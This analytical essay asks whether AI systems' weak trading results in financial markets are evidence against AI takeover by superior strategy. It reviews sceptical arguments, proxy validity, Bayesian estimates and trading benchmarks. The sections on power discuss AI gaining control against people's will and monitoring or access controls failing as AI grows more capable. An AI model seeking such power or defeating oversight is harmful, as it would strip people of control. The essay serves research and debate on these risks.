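# Financial markets as a test of strategic competence in AI takeover

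## Markets, strategy and the question of a proxy

In financial markets, people and firms buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other claims on wealth. Computers have traded alongside people for decades, and the results are numbers that anyone can compare. Some writers on artificial intelligence therefore treat trading results as evidence about whether an AI could win a struggle for control of a country or the world. The question is whether an AI's failure to beat the stock market would be a reason to doubt that it could do so.

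The larger worry is a takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's will. Nobody can run a takeover as an experiment, so people who want to judge its likelihood look for evidence in existing contests. The stock market is an attractive test because the stakes are real and the opponents try hard. In *there is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), drew a sceptical conclusion from the market because hedge funds (lightly regulated investment firms for wealthy clients) already train large models on price histories, yet most of the people doing so are not billionaires.

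Economists also use bond yields or share prices to infer what investors expect of AI progress. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took the low long-term interest rates of 2022 as a sign that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that US government bond yields fell around the time of 30 releases of major AI models. That work concerns what traders believe about AI, whereas the question here is what can be inferred about an AI from its own trading results.

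### What a trading score records

A trader estimates what an asset will be worth and compares that with today's price. The trader buys if the price looks too low and can sell short if it looks too high. Selling short means borrowing the asset, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. The trader must also decide how much money to stake, spread the stakes so that one mistake is not ruinous, get the orders filled at a decent price and choose when to get out. The economist Michael Jensen opens *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964* (1968) by dividing a fund manager's work into two parts, predicting prices and removing whatever risk a good spread of holdings can remove.

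Raw profit is a poor guide to investing skill, since almost everybody makes money in a rising market. Investors therefore compare their returns with a benchmark, the return from passively holding the relevant market. For large American companies the usual benchmark is the S&P 500 index, which rose 10% in the first half of 2026. According to *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), a scorecard from the company that runs the index, 67% of actively managed US large-company funds did worse than the index over those six months. In 2025 as a whole, 79% did worse.

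However, a fund manager can beat a benchmark without insight or any knowledge of the companies in the fund. Shares in small American companies rose 24% in the same half-year, 14 percentage points more than the S&P 500. A large-company fund that held nine tenths of its money in the S&P 500 and one tenth in a small-company index would have beaten the S&P 500 by about 1.4 points.

Alpha is meant to deal with this. It is the part of a return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. Suppose that in some year cash earns 1% and the stock market earns 9%. For every point by which the market beats cash, a fund's holdings typically beat it by 1.25 points, a sensitivity investors call beta. That exposure alone would earn 1% + 1.25 × (9% − 1%) = 11%. If the fund earns 12%, it beats the market by three points, but its alpha is one point, and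 the other two are a reward for bearing more risk.

Jensen introduced the measure as the constant term in a regression:

$$R_{j,t} - R_{F,t} = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,(R_{M,t} - R_{F,t}) + u_{j,t}$$

Here $R_{j,t}$ is the return of fund $j$ in period $t$, $R_{F,t}$ the return on a riskless asset, $R_{M,t}$ the return on the whole market, $\beta_j$ the fund's sensitivity to the market and $u_{j,t}$ a random error. A manager who can forecast prices tends to choose shares that do better than their risk alone predicts, which lifts $\alpha_j$ above zero. Someone who picks shares at random and holds them should get an alpha of zero, and a manager who spends money on forecasts that fail can do worse. A positive alpha can also be luck, which is why Jensen wanted a standard error to go with it. Later versions of the regression add terms for investment styles, such as favouring small companies, cheap shares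 or recent winners, so the small-company tilt described above no longer counts as skill.

Jensen was explicit that "performance" in this work meant only forecasting ability. Using alpha to measure strategy goes beyond what he had in mind when he invented it.

Competition keeps alpha scarce. Suppose a piece of news implies that a share trading at $100 will soon be worth $110. Traders who see the news buy the share, pushing its price up until it nears $110. Anyone who arrives later with the same news has nothing left to earn. Cochrane and Moskowitz describe this process in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* and quote economist Eugene Fama's 1970 definition of an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information. A looser definition is enough here: a market is efficient if its prices reflect available information well enough that few traders can predict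 errors in those prices.

A market can be efficient in this sense even if its prices turn out to be wrong in hindsight. Its prices also need not move at random, and Fama flatly rejected that common reading of efficiency in an interview with Walker, in *Eugene Fama*. The reward investors demand for holding risky assets can change over time, which makes returns partly predictable even if no one has made a mistake. In the same interview, Fama judged that only "a very small fraction" of professional investors show evidence of having information that the price does not already contain.

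### Strategic competence and returns to intelligence

Strategic competence is the ability to choose and adapt actions that achieve a goal against opponents who are also adapting. A general uses it to draw an enemy out of position, and a party leader uses it to split a rival coalition. Engineering problems can be just as hard, but they don't involve an opponent trying to defeat the engineer.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues for watching this ability in particular. Familiar milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" don't specify which capabilities would bring humanity to a point of no return. The essay proposes a narrower milestone, the "strategically superhuman" agent, which is an AI better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Comparing the AI with groups sets a high bar, because it must outperform a whole government or army rather than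 one gifted person. Markets set a similar bar, since a price pools the judgement of everyone who trades on it.

Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves in a given kind of contest when its reasoning improves. The phrase comes from economics. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explained it with an air force that needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Amodei suggested asking, in the same way, what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful. A trader might run short of capital or data, and someone seizing a country might run short of soldiers, followers or time.

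People disagree about how quickly the returns to intelligence fall off. The economics writer Noah Smith, at Noahpinion, sets out several of the positions. François Chollet, who designs tests of AI reasoning, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work eventually makes little difference. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI has left people far behind at chess, but they think few real tasks are like chess. In their view, chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast, say, an election, and trained humans are already close to that limit. Smith allows that such limits may exist but adds that machines have other advantages, since more hardware can run more copies of them and they can work through more data than any group of people could hold in mind. An AI could therefore do well in a contest even if the returns to intelligence itself were low.

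All of these writers expect the answer to vary with the task. So even if better reasoning were firmly shown to earn little in markets, extending that finding to struggles for power would require a further argument that markets are a good proxy for them.

### What makes a proxy valid

A proxy is something people measure to judge something else that they cannot measure directly. In this case, trading results are the proxy for strategic competence. A proxy is valid to the degree that scores on it support conclusions about what it stands for. Psychologists have argued over validity since the 1950s because they also want to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability.

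Samuel Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a test score, not to the test itself. A long run of losses may be an excellent reason to stop giving a trading program money, but what those losses imply about its ability to organise a coup remains an open question. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* also describes two general ways an interpretation can go wrong, and both apply to trading.

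Trading is a valid proxy only if it draws on the same abilities as a struggle over AI takeover. Messick calls the failure to cover those abilities construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test is too narrow. A driving test in an empty car park, for example, would measure steering and parking but not the ability to deal with other drivers.

The scores also have to vary with those abilities. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is not valid by this definition, even when the temperature happens to be 20 degrees. If weak and strong strategists both had an alpha near zero, that result would not be evidence of weakness.

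Finally, scores must not depend on factors that play no part in the target. Messick separated irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. A history exam written in dense prose understates what a poor reader knows, while a sight-reading test overstates the skill of a pianist who has already practised the piece. In trading, an obstacle peculiar to markets would make a machine look like a weaker strategist than it is, and a similarly peculiar convenience would make it look like a stronger one.

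A practical way to check such things goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who defined an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and then checked whether test scores showed those relations. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends this approach for language models, partly because Borsboom's definition requires the ability to exist as a real attribute inside the model, and it is unclear what that would mean. For markets, the approach would involve testing whether agents that trade well also do well at negotiation, war games or politics.

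Some AI tests fail a check of this sort. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models through 56 standard tests to see whether tests meant to measure the same trait ranked the models similarly. When they scored BBQ, a test of social bias, by accuracy, its ranking of the models agreed more closely with the rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests. A good BBQ score may therefore show that a model reasons well rather than that it is unbiased, yet developers often report no other bias test when they release a model. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, warns that where validity is low a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". The same is true of a low score, which the sceptical argument from markets relies on.

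### Markets and power struggles side by side

The table sets out six differences that bear on whether trading can serve as a proxy for the skills of a power struggle.

| | Financial markets | Struggles for power |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Profit or loss in money, compared with a benchmark and updated daily | Who holds control at the end, with no agreed score along the way |
| Permitted actions | Buying, selling, borrowing, staying out | Alliances, persuasion, deception, force, changing the rules |
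| Signals | Public prices and reports, mixed with a great deal of noise | Partial reports about particular opponents, often secret and sometimes deliberately false |
| Payoffs | Roughly in proportion to the stake and the price move | Often all or nothing, so that a narrow win can bring the whole prize |
| Number of trials | Up to thousands of trades a day | Few, sometimes only one, each in new circumstances |
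| What happens to a loser | Loses money and can often return with fresh capital | May lose office, liberty or life, and with it the chance to try again |

Both columns describe typical cases. "Struggles for power" covers coups, civil wars and contests for office, which differ a good deal. An election has fixed rules, a vote count and usually a later election, so it is closer to the market column than a civil war is. The market column describes ordinary legal trading, but a large investor can also lobby a regulator or buy a company outright and replace its managers, and a fund that has borrowed heavily can lose everything in a day.

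## The argument from weak trading results to safety from takeover

Sceptics argue that machines with great analytical power do poorly in financial markets, so intelligence helps little in complex contests, where many parties act at once and chance plays a large part. They conclude that an AI is unlikely to take over the world by out-planning the people who oppose it.

Weak trading results are evidence of low returns to intelligence elsewhere only if markets are a good proxy for other contests. Low returns to intelligence would protect against takeover only if an AI had to out-plan people to win. For example, they would offer little protection if governments had already handed AI systems control of their weapons and power grids.

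### Who holds which step

Geohot's post comes closest to making the whole argument. Hotz starts from the idea that intelligence is prediction, since a model that predicts well must contain a lot of knowledge about how the world works. He then asks whether a big enough model, trained on the entire internet, would take over the world, and answers with his hedge fund example.

Other sceptics defend the later steps without citing trading results. In *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, the newspaper columnist Ross Douthat assumes that a superintelligence could not foresee that a particular plot, by particular conspirators, would bring down a dictator in a particular month. His reason is that the world is too complex for extra intelligence to help much with prediction. He mentions stock market forecasting only as something a machine could do if it were able to make such predictions.

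AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives a broader list of doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. One is that some tasks may have little "headroom", or room for doing better than people already do. Noughts and crosses has none because people can play it perfectly. Long-range weather forecasting may have little because the weather is too chaotic for anyone to predict. Another doubt is that intelligence has to compete with money, allies and a reputation for honesty. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a small advantage compared with world domination. The essay still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern. It also argues that competitive tasks probably have plenty of headroom, because in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, being better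 than the opponent helps however good both sides already are.

People who expect high returns to intelligence also cite the stock market. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoyed Super Mario Bros. The people selling him the shares at $14.81 have heard of Super Mario too, so his knowledge earns him nothing. Someone can therefore accept that markets are very hard to beat and still think intelligence is worth a great deal elsewhere.

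### Long horizons and chaotic systems

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, makes the most detailed case for the later steps. They assume that some future AI will far outperform today's humans across many fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that an AI could pursue plans lasting years. But they doubt that such an AI would have a decisive advantage.

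The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design, a piece of software or a game of chess. Long-term goals need a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Examples include maximising a company's market value over the next decade and taking over the world.

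This matters because an AI trying to take over would face humans equipped with powerful short-term AI systems for writing code, finding security holes and analysing data. Barak and Edelman argue that for humans to lose control, AIs with long-term goals would have to be far more useful in several key domains than AIs without them. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If the second firm doesn't far outperform the first, people can have most of the benefits of AI without giving up control.

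Barak and Edelman expect the AI chief executive to gain little because sophisticated forecasting loses its advantage over simple methods as one looks further ahead. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple rule such as "expect the average for this time of year" over a few days, but the gap shrinks with time until the model does no better than the rule. Beyond that horizon the forecasting error levels off, and modest skill is enough to reach that level. They think that politics and business behave in much the same way because they involve large numbers of people who are each hard to predict. In support, they also cite Swedish cognitive scores, which are lower on average for politicians and chief executives than for doctors.

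A long chain of moves and countermoves can work in chess because the rules are fixed and nothing happens by chance. A strategy that spans ten years and depends on how hundreds of people react is much more fragile. An AI chief executive would also have to persuade its board to follow a plan that nobody could check, like a queen sacrifice justified only by an enormous tree of possible games.

There is a mathematical reason for horizons of this kind. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define chaotic systems as ones in which uncertainty grows exponentially. If an initial error $\delta_0$ grows at rate $\lambda$, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

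$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements ten times as precise would then extend the forecast by about 6.6 days. Another 6.6 days would require measurements a hundred times as precise as the originals. Even a forecaster of unlimited intelligence would face this constraint, because no instrument is perfectly precise. Barak and Edelman use "chaotic" more loosely and don't claim that economies meet the formal definition.

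*AI will change the world but won't take it over* also makes a separate argument about training. If an AI learns by trial and error, gets a reward only after $H$ steps, and has probability $d$ of hitting a dead end at each step, its chance of reaching the reward is $(1-d)^H$. With a 1% risk per step, that is 37% for 100 steps but about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The paper therefore predicts that developers will train powerful systems mainly on short tasks, and finds no reason why a system trained that way should acquire long-term ambitions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy is less sure, because running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to find out whether it is any good, so developers may feel pressure to train AI on the real-world results of its actions.

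The claim about chaos has drawn two main replies. One, made in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, is that humans also live in a chaotic world, so the same reasoning would imply that they can't plan successfully, yet they do. A defender could answer that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding, but that is a further claim that chaos theory doesn't establish.

The other reply is that predicting what will happen is different from steering, which means acting so that a chosen outcome happens. People can stay dry by building a roof even though they cannot forecast the weather a month ahead. According to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, expert players score mostly by keeping the ball out of the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. An AI might likewise prefer plans that work under many circumstances. But steering a chaotic system is also difficult,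 because the intended effect of a small push is soon lost unless someone keeps making corrections, and human opponents can make corrections of their own.

After both replies, Barak and Edelman still have a reasonable point about elaborate long-range schemes, but their argument is weaker against a simple plan that an AI revises every day. A reader's comment beneath their essay adds that an AI needs only one long-range strategy with a big advantage over humans, whereas their title implies that no such strategy exists. The essay itself makes the more modest claim that AI's greatest advantage will not be in strategy.

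Barak and Edelman's theory does not predict that machines will trade badly. They classify choosing a mix of stocks today to maximise next week's return as a short-term goal, and they count systems that execute trades as short-term AI, which they expect to excel at such tasks. Their theory is therefore consistent with machines trading well, and it would need some additional explanation if they traded poorly.

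Next week's share prices may already be too far ahead to predict, but the reason would be that traders compete away the predictable part of a price movement. Forecasting next week's weather doesn't make it any less predictable. Because competition shortens the period over which prices can be predicted, the length of that period is little evidence of how far ahead a general or a party leader can usefully plan.

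### Irreducible uncertainty and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will leave humans far behind, but their case doesn't depend on long horizons. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, combines an argument about the limits of skill with an argument about power.

On skill, they attribute the dominance of machines at chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most human activities. In other activities, they expect AI to be held back by irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict with the information available. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed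 by existing persuasion tests because the subjects have little to lose, in one case only a £20 bonus that goes to charity.

A standard way of scoring forecasts makes the idea more precise. Suppose the available information, used perfectly, implies that an event has probability $p$, and a forecaster says $q$. Score the forecast by its squared error, counting the outcome $X$ as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected error is

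$$E[(q-X)^2] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Better reasoning can remove only the 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that for elections and wars, the part trained humans could still remove is small. But the formula holds the available information fixed. A spy who reads the plotters' messages can forecast a coup much better than an analyst who reads the newspapers, and an AI might obtain information that human forecasters don't have.

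In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The best forecaster in a city will usually beat the best in a village, and new tools keep improving the best forecasts. An observer would have thought the limit was professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Alexander and his co-authors compare treating the best human performance so far as the limit to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

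This history is a good reason to distrust claims about where the ceiling is, but it doesn't show that much room remains below it. AI Futures concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, since forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields. Contests that score AI systems against superforecasters can help show how close forecasting is to that limit, but they would show much less about persuasion or planning. AI Impacts also distinguishes the height of a skill ceiling from how much skill each increase in intelligence adds below it. Returns to intelligence could be high for most of the way to the ceiling and then disappear once it is reached.

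Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power doesn't depend on their being right about forecasting. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and note that knowledge and tools have given humans an immense amount of it since prehistory, with hardly any change in their biology. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that AI's power must increase too, because people can monitor AI systems, audit them and give them access only to what a task requires. Like Barak and Edelman, they think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

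Alexander and his co-authors expect such controls to work while AI is close to human ability and to fail later. A company can protect itself from ordinary criminals with good passwords, but an intelligence agency that expects to face other intelligence agencies also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. This is a weak point in the comparison with AI-assisted humans, which assumes that the assistants are on the humans' side. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* adds that there may not be a tool for everything an independent AI can do. Still, it suggests that the gap could be small for large, important tasks, where a few extra minutes spent consulting a machine don't matter much.

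Two of the sceptics have since restated their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own early tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit the pace of society's transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

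Their present view is very different from the claim that intelligence yields little. An AI that consistently beat the stock market would fit that view, since it could make money from trades without any hospital, ministry or army changing how it works.

### How much a failure to beat the market should count

One can put rough numbers on the inference from trading results to returns to intelligence. Take two hypotheses, that returns to intelligence in complex contests are low and that they are high, and suppose that someone initially considers them equally likely. Then a capable machine trades for some years and earns no excess return, meaning no alpha above zero. Bayes' rule says how far that result should move the odds:

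$$\frac{P(\text{low}\mid\text{no excess})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{no excess})} = \frac{P(\text{low})}{P(\text{high})} \times \frac{P(\text{no excess}\mid\text{low})}{P(\text{no excess}\mid\text{high})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If returns to intelligence are low, the machine will very probably fail to beat the market, so let the probability of failure be 0.95. The table shows the results for two values of the probability of failure if returns are high. All these numbers are illustrative.

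| Probability of no excess return if returns to intelligence are low | Probability of no excess return if they are high | Belief in low returns after the machine fails | Belief in high returns after the machine succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% | 94% |

With a value of 0.80, failure is likely under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so belief in low returns rises only from 50% to 54%. With a value of 0.20, the same failure gives a ratio of 4.75 and raises that belief from 50% to 83%.

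Success would be more informative than failure on either set of figures. If the probability of failure is 0.80 when returns to intelligence are high, the probability of an excess return is 0.20, compared with 0.05 when they are low. An excess return would then favour high returns to intelligence by four to one. Success would be such strong evidence because it was unlikely to begin with. A sceptic who would treat a machine's failure as strong evidence should therefore be ready to change their mind if one succeeds.

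Even then, a trader can beat the market without dominating it. The Medallion fund, run by the quantitative investment firm Renaissance Technologies, reportedly returned 76% in 2020, but as Smith observes, Renaissance "didn't upend the world of finance".

Many failures don't necessarily add up to a strong case either. Five independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise belief in low returns from 50% to about 70%. But trading programs often fail for the same reason, such as competition from one another. If the first program failed for that shared reason, the next four failures add very little evidence.

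A trading failure is even weaker evidence about takeover. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of an AI taking over by superior strategy is 1% if returns to intelligence are low and 20% if they are high. Someone who considers the two equally likely should put the chance at 10.5%. After a trading failure, it falls to 9.7% with the value of 0.80 and to 4.3% with 0.20. Both calculations assume that returns to intelligence in markets and in struggles for power rise and fall together. If they don't, the change should be even smaller.

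The strength of the argument therefore depends almost entirely on how likely a machine would be to fail in the market even if intelligence were very valuable in complex contests. People who put this probability near 0.20 expect a superior mind to find and profit from pricing errors that everyone else has missed. Those who put it near 0.80 expect the machine to be in the same position as the uncle with his Nintendo shares, whose opponents already know what he knows. The probability also depends on which machine is trading. If every large fund uses a similar model, none of them has an edge over the others, however clever the model is. A machine far more capable than every other trader would be a better test, and people who believe in high returns to intelligence would find its failure harder to explain away.

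## What machines have earned in markets

In his remark about hedge funds, Hotz assumes that machines with great analytical power earn little in markets. But the machines that trade range from general-purpose language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and will pick shares if asked, to systems that investment firms have spent decades building solely for trading.

### Language models trading on public news

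Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, describes rta-bench-1, one of the most careful tests so far of language models as traders. Six models from four companies traded 56 large American stocks in three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, each model received a summary of prices, its own holdings and recent headlines, and replied with a list of orders. It started with $100,000, paid realistic trading costs, could hold at most ten stocks and could not sell short. Wang analysed 91 runs, each with one model trading through one period.

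Replaying past markets can in two ways make a trader look better than it is, and the design of rta-bench-1 tries to deal with both. One is the timing of news. Companies often publish their results just after the market closes, so a replay that matches headlines to prices by date lets the trader act on news at a price set before anybody had read it. Wang tested a simple rule of buying after good company news and selling short after bad. It gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline appeared at its true time and the trade went through at the next morning's opening price. In rta-bench-1, models see only headlines published before they decide, and their orders are also filled at the next opening.

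The other problem is that models may have read about 2020 and 2022 during training. Given no data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual shares had moved during 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. Wang therefore ran each period both with real names and with names and dates disguised.

In the disguised runs, the models trailed the S&P 500 in 2026 and beat it in 2022. A rough calculation from Wang's figures shows that most of this pattern comes from how much cash the models held.

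| Period | Return of an S&P 500 fund | Agents' average share of money in stocks | Return from holding only that share in the fund | Range of the six models' average returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +12.1% | 57% | +6.9% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | 44% | −8.2% | −8.4% to +1.4% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | 49% | +8.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |

The fourth column excludes interest on cash. Someone who put 44% of their savings in an index fund at the start of 2022, kept the rest in cash and made no further trades would have beaten the index by about ten points, as the models did, without choosing any shares.

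To separate exposure from skill, Wang used a regression like Jensen's, with added terms for small companies, growth companies and recent winners. No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to these styles accounted for 78% of the return.

A single run is a weak test because its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year. Only an alpha of around 14% a year would have been significant, and even half that would be an excellent result for most fund managers. Luck had a large effect on the results of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which usually bought one share and kept it. Its average alpha was +7.7% in 2020 and −8.7% in 2026. The average over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so the group as a whole is very unlikely to have had an edge, although there could still be one good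 trader among the six.

Wang also scored each of the 9,101 purchases and sales. For each one, a program swapped the chosen share a thousand times for a random share from the same sector on the same day, and checked where the real choice ranked. A trader without skill would average the 50th percentile, and the models averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, so unusually bad runs were about as common as unusually good ones.

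### Whether the market or the trader was at fault

Some of this failure is what an efficient market would produce. The models that traded actively bought the shares with the most favourable headlines, and they responded especially strongly to earnings news, which moves prices most. But the price had mostly moved by the time they could trade. When Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, their returns fell by only 0.3 points on average, well within the range of chance.

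Other failures look like bad trading. The agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. A mechanical rule that follows price trends made 67% in the same year. That figure is inflated because the 56 shares are today's largest companies, and holding all of them in equal amounts would have made 40%. But the models chose from the same list and made less than either strategy.

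In the memory test, GPT-5.6 Luna remembered a good deal about how shares had moved in 2022, yet its forecasts for that year were no better when it could see the companies' real names. Across all the models, showing the real names mostly just led agents to hold more stock. Market efficiency can't explain why an agent fails to use helpful information it already has. Such an agent might do badly in politics or war for the same reason, and to that extent its trading failure is better evidence about strategy than a failure caused by competition would be. However, a different prompt might have led Luna to use what it remembered.

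The models could carry out a plan. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain, the share of its money in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. Wang advises people who build trading agents to supply the advantage themselves, from private data or a tested signal, and let the model act on it.

These results cover only six models, ranging from a small one whose weights anyone can download to mid-size commercial products, and include none of the strongest models of 2026. The models made each decision in a single reply, without tools or long-term memory. They had no private data, traded about once a week and chose among huge companies that thousands of professionals already watch. A model might do better with small companies, whose prices react more slowly to news. Wang also tested short selling and borrowing in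 a smaller study with nine shares and index funds. Alpha stayed negative in all but one setting, and no model chose to borrow.

### Live tests that report profits

Three tests from 2025 seem more encouraging. They avoid the memory problem by using markets that the models could not have read about, either live or replayed from very recent months, but their samples are short as a result.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade 20 large American shares from March to June 2025. They report in their results table that eight of the 13 returned between 1.1% and 2.5%, against 0.4% for buying and holding the shares, yet they write in their summary that most models struggled to beat buying and holding.

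The margin is small, and holding a little cash could account for it. The models started with only cash, while the comparison portfolio was fully invested from the first day and at one point fell 15.2% from its peak. A trader who happened to hold a tenth of the money in cash during that fall would have lost about 1.5 points less, and would have kept most of that lead by buying in before prices recovered. Luck also changed the results from run to run. Repeated runs of Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about as large as its lead. StockBench also charged no trading costs.

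The results depended on the period tested. Every model did worse than buying and holding from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and better from May to August, when prices rose. Traders would get that pattern if they favoured shares that swing more than average, even without any insight into which companies were underpriced. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place in the falling market to first in the rising one.

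*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on live prices for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. All 21 made money in American shares, with gains between 1.8% and 6.3%. The results don't include a buy-and-hold portfolio, so we can't tell whether the models did better than holding the shares, and they also leave out trading costs. The same models bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on events such as a ceasefire or a change in interest rates. Seventeen of them lost money there, and one lost 58%. Success in one market had almost no correlation with success in the other.

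Yu and colleagues argue that the models were not guessing at random. They recalculated the returns as if each model had held the portfolio it chose some days earlier, since a trader who reacts sensibly to events should do worse with stale decisions. On Polymarket, the delay cost about 2%. In shares, a two-day delay very slightly improved returns, which is evidence against the models having picked up anything valuable from the day's news.

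Over so short a period, chance alone could produce the whole ranking in shares. If a year of trading has a standard error of 7.2%, as in Wang's runs, then 50 of the year's 252 trading days have one of about

$$7.2 \times \sqrt{50/252} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The best and worst models in LiveTradeBench were 4.5 points apart. A gap of that size would not be surprising among 21 traders of equal skill, though this is only a rough guide because the portfolios in the two tests differ.

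*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim. It reports on Agent Market Arena, a live contest that combined four designs of trading program with five language models, and concludes that such agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". However, its results from the contest's first two months look quite different.

| Asset | Return from buying and holding | Combinations that did better, out of 20 |
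|---|---|---|
| Tesla shares | +46.9% | 0 |
| BioMarin shares | −6.9% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 |
| Ether | +18.6% | 5 |

That makes 23 successes in 80 attempts. Most came from BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell, so a trader could beat buying and holding by doing nothing. The count also overstates the number of separate successes, because one of the four designs, a simulated hedge fund with many specialist roles, got identical returns whichever language model it used. Just two sets of trades by this design account for all five successes in Ether and five of those in BioMarin. The same design lost 29% on Tesla.

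None of the three tests adjusts for exposure to the market and to investment styles, so their profits are compatible with Wang's finding of no alpha. They don't confirm that finding, because none of the tests could have detected a real edge of 3% a year.

### Hedge funds that use AI

Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Investment firms were using them long before people asked chatbots for share tips, and the firms' records cover years of trading with real money. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found that AI hedge funds once outperformed other hedge funds, but that their lead later shrank, even among early adopters.

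*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) of a study it issued, covers 7,896 American hedge funds with returns from 2005 to 2024. The study counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for making predictions and trading signals. Before 2017, these funds beat the others by about 50 basis points (0.5 percentage points) a month, or roughly 6% a year. In later years, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

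Skilled firms may be more likely to try AI, which would make AI look better than it is. To check, the researchers compared AI funds with "sibling" funds that the same firms ran without AI. The AI funds outperformed their siblings by about 35 basis points a month, or a little over 4% a year. This suggests that the AI strategies contributed much of the lead.

The 50-point and 35-point figures are reasonably close, given that they measure different things. The 50-point figure compares AI funds with all other hedge funds in the early years, while the 35-point figure removes whatever the parent firm contributes. NBER gives a single figure for siblings, not one for each period, so it isn't evidence that AI funds still have a lead today. The estimated rate of decline also fits, since the monthly lead shrank by about 6 basis points every year, and at that rate a lead of 50 would be gone in a little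 over eight years.

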